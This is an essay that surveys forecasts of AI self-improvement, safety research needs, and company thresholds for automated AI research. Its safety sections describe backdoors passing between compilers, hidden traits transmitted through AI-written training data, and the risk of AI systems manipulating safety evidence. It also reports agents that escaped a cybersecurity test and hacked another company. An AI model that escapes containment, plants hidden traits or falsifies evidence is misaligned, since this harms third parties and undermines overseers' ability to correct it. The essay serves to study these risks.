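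In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the automated researcher an "internal goal", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself. The definition covers well-defined tasks under human direction and sets no minimum success rate. Still, OpenAI's agents do carry out such tasks, so the claim seems fair, even if the test was easy to pass.

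The 2028 goal is more specific about the route to AGI, because OpenAI describes a researcher that works "under human supervision". If OpenAI met this goal exactly on time, humans and AI would still be working as a team nine months before Clark's forecast period ends.

### The AI 2027 group changes its mind

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. By January 2026, members of the group didn't expect autonomous coding until the early 2030s. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because coding agents had improved faster than expected.

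In November the group's dates moved again. Lifland and colleagues now expect two milestones:

- A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At this point a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- There is a 35–65% chance that AI which outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

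Their main reason is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a chance of under 4% to a speed-up this large by November. They then estimated the date of the first milestone in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
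| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each point on the capabilities index adds | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model and keep only the results that match the speed-up METR found | February 2027 |

The five dates are close together, but they are not independent because they rely largely on evidence about one company. If Anthropic's progress is slower than METR believes, most of them are too early. The February date also seems less reliable than the rest. Such a large speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so this method relies on the model's most unusual results. In the typical result of this kind, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with how agents handled open-ended research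 questions. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong and reached no strong conclusion.

These forecasts imply that AI systems will master AI research before they master everything else. That has to happen for self-improving AI to build the first AGI. But the first milestone compares AI working alone with people working without AI, so a company could reach it and still get better results from people and AI working together than from either alone.

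### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that if researchers at Anthropic now do about a year's work in a month, they will soon have better AI systems, which will speed them up even more. She adds that if this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra calls this extrapolation naive and the tenfold uplift behind it very uncertain. Cotra works at METR but bases the argument on the public version of the assessment, which redacts the reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speed-up. The growth models also imply that even a tenfold uplift doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

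The extrapolation also involves people working faster and faster with AI, so it starts with a team of humans and machines. If the extrapolation is right, such a team could make enormous progress while people are still part of it.

### Forecasts that share their evidence

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects forecasts that people changed after METR's assessment. For example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. These changes show how much METR's finding impressed people who follow AI closely, but they are not further evidence for it, because they all depend on the finding and would be wrong if it were wrong.

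Clark's forecast came six months before METR's assessment, so it doesn't have this problem, and Clark can see evidence inside Anthropic that outsiders can't. But a small group of people produces much of the evidence, models and predictions. Clark co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues with OpenAI's chief scientist and Tom Davidson of Forethought, whose growth models many forecasters use.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's finding is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

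### Interviews and surveys

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same path, in which AI systems first speed up researchers' work, then handle parts of the research while people set the overall direction, and finally run whole research cycles alone.

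Participants generally expected people working with AI tools to come first and self-improving AI later. One professor thought that once people became the bottleneck, companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means". Participants disagreed about what would happen after AI systems became autonomous developers, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were.

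The sample probably favours people who take self-improvement seriously, because Field and colleagues found many of the 182 researchers they invited through papers and workshops on related topics or through personal contacts. They also defined an intelligence explosion as a process that eventually "no longer requires human intervention", which excludes very fast progress that still needs people.

Larger surveys have covered speed or dates. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Another estimate, conditional on AI outperforming human researchers on month-long projects,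 was 18%. Cunningham and colleagues list the study next to Clark's 60%, but the estimates are of different things, because progress could triple in speed while people stay in charge, and AI could build its own successor without that speedup.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050. Together, these suggest only about a 40% chance by 2050.

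Part of the gap between 2050 and the AI 2027 group's dates comes from how the institute defines AGI. Its AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But the AI 2027 group's second milestone is also very demanding, so most of the disagreement must be about the pace of progress.

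### Doubts about the loop

Eryk Salvaggio, a writer on technology, doubts that recent progress leads to self-improvement at all. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that much of this progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Code can be checked this way, so AI systems have become very good at writing it. This does not mean they are improving at the other things needed to build a better successor.

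This point is strong and fits the experiments, in which agents did far worse without an automatic score. Salvaggio cites the open-ended research questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, on which agents kept pursuing failed ideas.

Salvaggio also compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone placed near its own speaker. Copies of one model tend to choose similar tasks and ideas, so without new input the loop amplifies its own noise. The loop needs a signal about what counts as better, and a way to change that signal when it stops being useful. Salvaggio says a model currently can't generate equally good signals for every part of its own design.

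The microphone comparison is less convincing than the point about checkable answers. An experiment gives an AI system new information, while a microphone only picks up the speaker's own sound. Salvaggio accepts that it's possible to build more variety into the loop, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did some of this by keeping an archive of different agents. But new information helps only if the agents change course when an experiment fails, so Salvaggio's objection applies to agents that ignore the results.

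Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts more of the case for automated research but argues that an AI system could become superhuman at AI research and still be unable to match top experts in other fields, perhaps because nobody has collected the necessary data from those fields. METR's assessment does not cover this step. If Tadepalli is right, AGI could take much longer than the AI 2027 group expects. Self-improving AI might still build it, because AI systems would have taken over AI research long before.

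*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that AI companies might need more and more automation just to maintain the current pace. METR found a faster pace at Anthropic, which is evidence against this, at least for tasks that a computer or a model can grade.

Some sceptics still see a substantial chance of very fast progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

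### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In late 2025, the median expert in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, but an error of several years is still large.

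The institute's spring 2026 survey had a similar problem. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This is a good reason to suspect that the panel's date for AGI is also too late, though success on software tasks may not be a reliable guide to everything else in the panel's definition of AGI.

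*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake and was too optimistic about many of the measurements. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But by their November estimate, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the original scenario. If METR is right, *AI 2027* was too cautious about this speedup, the measurement most relevant to self-improvement.

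Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts less, and only company leaders were generally too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If Clark's forecast takes longer by the same factor, AI would be able to build its successor alone between the end of 2028 and 2034. This range is rough because Todd's factor comes from predictions about much shorter periods.

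None of these forecasts covered whether people were still needed, so someone could have predicted every score correctly and still be wrong about who will build AGI.

### Why the route is hard to score

A forecast that self-improving AI will build AGI can be hard to score even after the event, because the same history can support either answer depending on how experts define AGI. Suppose people at a company reject half of their AI agents' research proposals in 2027, 5% in 2028, 1% in 2029 and none in 2031. If experts agree that AGI arrived in 2028, forecasters who predicted that people working with AI tools would build it have a good case. If experts use a stricter test that isn't met until 2031, those who predicted self-improving AI seem to have been right.

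The Forecasting Research Institute lets its panel vote on whether AGI exists instead of choosing a test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* would count Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously couldn't do any of several things, such as automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Both approaches are better than having no test, but people could still disagree about what is obvious.

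Forecasts about what AI could do are also hard to check, because nobody can be sure that an AI system could build its successor alone until a company lets it try. The AI 2027 group's milestones depend on which a company would prefer to keep if it had to choose between its AI systems and its staff, but no company has to make that choice. Measuring the length of tasks that AI can complete may not settle the question either. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group says it is unclear how long a task an AI system would have to complete before it could replace a company's programmers, or whether any length would be enough.

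Forecasters could instead predict how often, in 2028, people at a leading company will overrule its AI agents' choice of research projects. That question would have a definite answer, though the company would have to publish it.

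## Which route needs safety research

Forecasts leave both routes open, so safety researchers have to decide how much to prepare for each. Their work includes alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour what its developers and users intend, and finding ways to control a system that isn't aligned. There are three positions on which route needs this work:

1. Only self-improving AI needs safety research in advance, because a human-machine team can inspect each version and correct it before building the next.
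2. Teams need the research just as much, because people can't review everything AI systems produce, and a capable system can do harm without ever improving itself.
3. Early AI systems can help with safety research too, so the progress that makes AI more capable also makes it easier to keep safe.

### Can a team fix problems as it goes?

Weston and Foerster argue that people can steer research they take part in, which is the main premise for leaving safety to the team. But they think safety research should be under way now, because it would be too late to add it once the systems are in full use.

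Being able to correct mistakes is an advantage. Suppose a team's tests have a 50% chance of catching a certain flaw in each version, independent of earlier rounds. The chance that the flaw survives ten versions is then about 0.1%. But more rounds of testing won't help if nobody has thought to test for the flaw.

The team also needs time for inspection, and human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues cite company figures showing that the share of its research and development work AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Spot checks help catch repeated flaws. If people read one change in eight, they have a 93% chance of seeing at least one of 20 changes affected by a careless habit, but only a 12.5% chance of seeing a single harmful change.

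Chan and colleagues also warn that people who do less of the work could lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. A team might therefore get worse at inspecting AI's work as the amount to inspect grows. The team could use AI to inspect the work, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable.

Teams of people working with AI tools would have a chance to correct each version, which is a good reason to prefer that route. It is a weaker reason to delay safety research, because people need to know how to inspect an AI system before they can correct it, and much of that research is about how to do so.

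### Harm without self-improvement

The danger may not depend on self-improvement at all. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), answered critics who thought that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had spent too much time on the subject. Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who both worked there, say that MIRI mainly used self-improvement to argue that sufficiently smart AI would leave people far behind, which many people doubted at the time. (A reader objected that MIRI, under an earlier name, had actually intended to build a seed AI.)

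They now think people might "fumble their way to AGI that can do crazy stuff" before it has done much to improve itself. Such a system's mind might be too complicated and untidy for it to work out how to improve, but it might still be able to invent nanotechnology that kills everyone.

The argument holds without that extreme example, because breaking into computers and designing better AI are different skills, and an AI system could learn either one first. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of a cybersecurity test and hacked into another company without having built any successors.

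In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib goes further and doubts that AI systems would choose to improve themselves. He worries that focusing on unimportant paths to danger could make people overlook the most important ones. An AI system that couldn't be sure its successor would share its aims would have the same reason to hesitate as people. But companies currently decide whether to build a successor, so an AI system's reluctance might not stop them.

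Teams working with AI tools probably need most of the same safety research as self-improving AI, because the harm a finished AGI could do depends on its abilities and aims, whoever built it. But Soares and Bensinger expect a self-improving system to be even harder to understand and align, so that route probably needs some additional research.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Some researchers think AI itself can do much of this work. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune points to methods he and his colleagues developed for automatically finding surprising abilities and failures in leading models, which could help developers understand and patch them. Clune co-founded a company that works on self-improving AI, so he has an interest in this being true. He also says he takes the risks very seriously and has lost sleep over them.

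Weston and Foerster argue that many present harms happen because models aren't capable enough. For example, people can trick a model into breaking its rules, or "jailbreak" it, because it doesn't recognise the trick. A more capable model might recognise it, and could also help researchers find a general solution. Anthropic's agents have already made progress on one alignment problem.

This is convincing for failures of understanding, but less so for a model with bad aims, which would get better at pursuing them as it became more capable.

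Even if AI speeds up safety research, that research may still fall behind model-building. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build each new model, and its safety researchers need 10 months to make that model safe. If AI makes model-building three times as fast and safety research twice as fast, a new model arrives every 4 months but needs 5 months of safety work, so the researchers fall another month behind with each model. To keep up, they would need to work at least 2.5 times as fast as before.

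AI may also be unable to speed up some of the work. If the company spends 3 of the 10 months watching how people use the model, AI can't cut the total below 3 months. The company would then have to release models less often than it could build them, or release some before finishing the safety work.

AI will probably help with some parts of safety research much more than others. In experiments, AI systems have done best when a program could score their progress. A program can score a search for prompts that make a model break its rules, because each prompt either works or doesn't. Judging whether a model's aims are good has no such score, and a mistake there could do far more damage.

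Developers also have to act on what the AI finds. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a security project, and that the bottleneck is now patching vulnerabilities rather than finding them. A system that found ten thousand ways for a new model to misbehave might likewise find problems faster than its developers could fix them.

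Finally, the helpful AI systems have to exist before the dangerous ones. Drexler assumed this in 2015, when he proposed ways to use superintelligent problem-solving to manage superintelligence. Developers would keep earlier copies of a system to return to. They would also have AI rewrite the system in the most compact form that could still learn, then control what information it received. Drexler expected the rewriting to remove plans and knowledge that the system didn't need for learning.

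His proposals depend on AI becoming good at improving AI before it becomes a dangerous agent, or on developers being able to go back and arrange things that way. Soares and Bensinger's untidy AGI becomes a dangerous agent first. If they are right, developers could face a dangerous system before they have AI that can do the hardest safety research.

In Drexler's plan, a flaw in the AI system that does the rewriting could also affect the result. Any plan to have AI make its successors safe has this problem.

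### Thompson's compiler

Anthropic worries that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones. Programmers have known about a similar problem for decades, in which a compromised compiler corrupts the new compilers built with it.

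Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), began with a harmless case of a compiler passing on information that no longer appears in its source code. If programmers want the compiler for the language C to accept a new symbol for a character called the vertical tab, they first have to write the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source code. Once they have compiled this version, they can replace the number with the symbol, because the working compiler now contains the number and will pass it on to every new compiler. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

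A harmful change can pass from one compiler to the next in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that it secretly weakened the security of one important program whenever it translated that program. He also made it add both alterations to any new version of the compiler it translated, so he could then delete them from the source code. People could read every line of that code without finding anything wrong, and rebuilding the compiler would not remove the flaw. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) reports that Thompson used the altered compiler on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and that nobody there ever detected it.

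An AI system could pass on a flaw in a similar way if it writes the training code or data for its successor and the people who read it see nothing wrong. The comparison is loose, because Thompson planted his flaw deliberately, while an AI system might pass one on by accident. Training is also much less precise than a compiler, which copies the flaw exactly, so a flaw in an AI system could fade or get worse over several generations.

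### Wheeler's check

Rebuilding a compiler with itself and checking for the same result, as Rust's developers do, wouldn't reveal Thompson's flaw, because the altered compiler reproduces itself perfectly. The security researcher David A. Wheeler developed a check that can reveal it, based on an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The check has four steps:

1. Take the source code that supposedly produced the suspect compiler.
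2. Translate it with a second, independent compiler. The resulting program will probably look different from the suspect compiler, but it should do the same job, because it comes from the same source code.
3. Use this new program to translate the source code again.
4. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the source code accurately describes the suspect compiler, the two will be identical, for the same reason that versions B and C were in the earlier worked example. If the suspect compiler adds something that isn't in its source code, the results will differ.

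The second compiler can be slow and even have hidden flaws, provided they don't affect this translation. An attacker would have to tamper with both compilers to escape detection, which is difficult because the person checking can choose the second one after the attack. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports using the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one containing a deliberate attack.

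The check shows only that the source code matches the compiler, not that the compiler is harmless. Wheeler mentions a Microsoft compiler that quietly added data-collection code to the programs it translated. His check typically wouldn't catch something like that. But after a compiler passes, people can read its source code to find out what it does, which is much easier than reading machine code.

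AI developers can't use the same check on a neural network. The nearest thing to its source code is the training program and an enormous amount of data, and nobody can work out how the finished model will behave by reading these. Training also usually involves randomness, so an exact comparison of the networks from two runs could show a difference even if nothing was wrong.

Bringing in an independent system is still useful. A company could have an unrelated model write some of the training data or review the code, and then investigate any large differences. This would work less well if the two models had similar flaws, which seems quite possible when developers train them on much of the same internet text.

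### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely followed in their own experiments:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love an animal such as cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
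2. Software removes every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. The researchers train another model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student model sometimes picks up the teacher's preference. Cloud and colleagues found that this happened reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. It also happened in Qwen2.5, a small open model, but only when the preference was for cats, penguins, pandas or phoenixes.

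One explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly affects which number it picks when several would do equally well. No single choice reveals much, but the student learns from thousands of them. Nief and colleagues cite evidence for this from Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the effect disappeared when the student didn't learn from the numbers that it and the teacher would have chosen differently.

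Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They trained their students with LoRA, which saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on, though the best size varied with the animal, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Before training, one student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt.

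Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, produced the effect much more widely. They added a fixed pattern to the teacher's internal activity to push it towards a particular answer, rather than telling it what to prefer. The preference then reached students in all four models they tried, even when they retrained the whole model. They also cite Feng, who found the original effect with every size of LoRA add-on after adjusting the other training settings.

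Morgulis and Hewitt's method can transmit whole statements, such as "AI is superior to humans", from a teacher model to a student model. The students became more likely to produce these statements, though the probability remained low. Morgulis and Hewitt describe the effects as modest in other studies where misalignment passed from teacher to student. Those students became slightly worse in general but did not acquire a specific harmful aim.

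*Subliminal Steering* also describes a method that might become a practical test for screening training data. Morgulis and Hewitt froze the student model and trained a single pattern of internal activity on the teacher's numbers. The trained pattern was very similar to the one they had added to the teacher, and it could make the model describe the hidden preference in words. So far they have tried the method only on data in which they had hidden something themselves.

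*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that work with images as well as text. The effect can get stronger as the student trains on more of the teacher's data, which matters because AI companies use a lot of such data. The student also picked up some of the teacher's way of writing. Across 334 cases where the models had chosen the same image, the student's wording was closer to the teacher's than a comparison model's was in 168 and further away in 71.

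These experiments are very different from an AI system corrupting its successor. Most of them involve preferences for favourite animals, which the researchers instilled on purpose. Nief and colleagues, and Morgulis and Hewitt, also used a teacher and a student that started as the same model, so their results don't show that a trait would pass to a model with a new design.

They also cover only one step, from teacher to student. If each generation passed on 80% of a trait's strength, about 11% would be left after ten generations, whereas if each made the trait 20% stronger, it would be about six times as strong. Researchers could test whether traits more typically fade or grow by giving a small model a harmless preference, then training a series of small models, each on data generated by the one before.

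Hidden traits are a problem for human-machine teams as well as for self-improving AI. A team that uses AI to write its training data could read every list of numbers the AI produces and still approve lists that carry hidden traits. So AI systems can pass on flaws as soon as they produce part of their successor, even if people make all the decisions.

### Proving that each successor is safe

Tests can miss flaws, so some researchers would prefer proofs. The Gödel machine was meant to prove every change, but this is impractical for most AI systems. Proofs are more practical for compilers, which only have to preserve the behaviour of the programs they translate.

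Adam Chlipala (2026), in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, explains how one proof can cover a whole series of successors:

1. People write a compiler and prove that it preserves the behaviour of every program it translates. A computer checks the proof.
2. The compiler is a program too, so when it translates its own source code, the new compiler must behave like the source code that people proved correct.
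3. The new compiler is therefore also correct, and so is the next one it produces, however many times they repeat the process.

The verified compiler CakeML can compile itself, but the best-known one, CompCert, can't, because it translates C and is written in another language. Chlipala proposes a more ambitious self-compiling compiler as a practice problem for AI safety. It would use a lot of computing power to search for better versions of itself, while proofs guaranteed that each version was still correct. Researchers could then study a kind of recursive self-improvement with little risk of a disaster.

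The first proof that a system is correct has to come from outside it. ezyang (2011), a programming blogger, gives the example of a program that checks proofs about programs, including itself. A useless checker that always returned "correct" would also pass its own check. The F* developers therefore had to prove their language's checker correct in a different language first. Wheeler's second compiler has a similar role, since a compiler can't be used alone to show that it is trustworthy either.

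Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about itself, needn't stop this process. People can choose one set of rules for proofs at the start and require every successor to come with a proof under those rules. No successor then has to prove that the rules are sound, though everyone has to trust that they are.

The proofs cover only what people remember to write down. Chlipala gives the example of an email server that may list an employee's messages in any order. It could choose an order that depended on what was in the boss's inbox, leaking information without breaking any rule. Even if people fix the order, the time the server takes to reply might still reveal something. Chlipala suggests writing a menu of completely specified behaviours, all of them acceptable, and letting the system choose one, so that it could surprise people only when it made that choice.

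Writing that menu for an AI system would be extremely difficult. A compiler's successor has to preserve behaviour, but a more capable AI system is meant to behave differently from the last one. Proving that the difference was acceptable would require a precise definition of acceptable behaviour in situations nobody has thought of yet. Chlipala also doubts that systems built mainly with deep learning will ever meet a good definition of alignment, and suggests considering designs that are easier to specify.

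Weston and Foerster hope that AI systems with superhuman skill in the theory of machine learning could make provably safe AI possible. Such systems might find a proof, but people would still have to decide what needs to be proved.

In the meantime, proofs could be very useful for the ordinary software around a model. Developers could prove, for example, that an agent can't open certain files or that a compiler hasn't changed the training program. These proofs would hold even if the model had bad aims, as long as the hardware worked properly and the proofs covered every way to do the same harm.

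### What each route needs

The two routes have many of the same research needs:

| Research need | Route | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the abilities and aims of a finished model | Both | Tests for many abilities, but no reliable score for aims |
| Finding hidden traits in AI-written training data | Both | Early success with small models and planted preferences |
| Proving that the software around a model is secure | Both | Working proofs for compilers and some other programs |
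| Helping people review far more work than they can read | Mainly teams | Spot checks and AI reviewers, which miss many flaws |
| Keeping enough human expertise to overrule AI advice | Mainly teams | Mostly a warning so far |
| Keeping aims stable over many generations without correction | Mainly self-improving AI | Experiments with a single step from teacher to student |
| Stopping the process when nobody is watching | Mainly self-improving AI | Some hope that AI systems would stop themselves |

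Safety research that helps teams working with AI tools would also help prepare for self-improving AI. If people can't tell whether one AI-built successor has inherited a flaw, they have no good reason to think a hundred in a row will be safe. Research on self-improving AI is less useful to a team that never intends to hand over control, but that team would still want to know whether flaws grow from one generation to the next.

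The routes differ more in when they need safety research to be ready than in whether they need it. A team that finds a problem in its latest model can stop work and study it, but a process that runs without people needs a reliable way to stop, and that has to be ready before the process starts. Anthropic suggests that AI systems might be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't solve alignment, but a system with flawed judgement might not stop.

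Before people leave the development process, safety researchers need to understand how flaws pass from one generation of AI to the next. If companies hand tasks over to AI one at a time, that deadline could go by without anyone noticing.

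## Where companies and governments draw the line

Some AI companies have set thresholds meant to warn them before people lose control of AI development, and some politicians want to ban development beyond that point. A threshold or ban can depend on how fast AI improves, whether AI could do the work without people, or whether people have actually stopped directing it.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since July 2026, the company crosses its threshold for automated AI research if either of these is true:

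1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
2. Progress is at least twice as fast as before, or Anthropic expects it to be. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the increase, and likely that progress will speed up further if the trend continues.

The first condition is about what AI could do without people, whether or not people are still involved. The second is about speed, and people working with AI can meet it.

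In March 2025, Anthropic's policy had a separate threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The current version has no such threshold, so AI could replace most of a research team without meeting the first condition. Anthropic concedes that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with less demanding consequences.

Doubling the pace means that the company makes two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the company would have to achieve a factor of about 81 in one year. Cotra's calculation implies that doubling researchers' productivity would fall well short of that.

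The old pace is either the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, whichever is faster.

The July version also excludes cases where AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, and progress would halve without AI but keeps its old pace with it. AI has then doubled progress compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic doesn't count this because there is no particular reason to expect the pace to rise. A company could therefore depend on AI for half its progress or more without meeting the speed condition. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and has proven difficult to put into practice.

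### What follows when Anthropic crosses it

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment, and promises to publish its findings, subject to outside review.

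Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says developers should make a strong argument that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. It says they should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence, since by then those systems may be doing much of the research that produces it. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations on its own.

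Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, and it can't yet make a strong argument that its own model is safe. The other is when all the competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's protections are worse than theirs. Neither commitment applies if a close competitor has weak protections, which is probably when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

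Anthropic's policy was stricter before February 2026. It had pledged to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This worry is reasonable, but no company will pause if they all act on it.

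One part of the policy does depend on whether people take part in the research. Anthropic's public risk reports, issued every three to six months, must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. So if Anthropic removed people from a large part of its research, it would have to discuss the risks publicly, but this rule wouldn't require it to bring people back.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

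METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge how close its models were to automating research, because most of its tests had become too easy for the models. By August, Anthropic was tracking the pace of its research, and its risk report that month put the acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had causes other than AI, but thought AI had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then.

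METR reviewed this part of the report with access to the private version. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

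Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale show that its position changed quickly in November. On November 2, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra argued from METR's broader assessment that Anthropic had already met it. On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

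Companies can be legally liable for misleading investors, so the announcement is probably more careful than a blog post would be. But the announcement doesn't mean that AI can do without Anthropic's researchers. The company met the speed condition, but the Mythos 5.2 document says the model doesn't seem close to replacing them.

Anthropic did not slow development broadly after its earlier warnings either. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and it had no plans to release a stronger internal model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But a company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

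### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Evidence for that can be either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

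OpenAI's High threshold describes an assistant, so it applies to people working with AI. The Critical threshold is about AI working without people, but OpenAI accepts speed as evidence of that, so a team that became five times faster while still directing the work could also receive the Critical rating.

OpenAI doesn't release a High model until it judges that its safeguards have made the risks small enough. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

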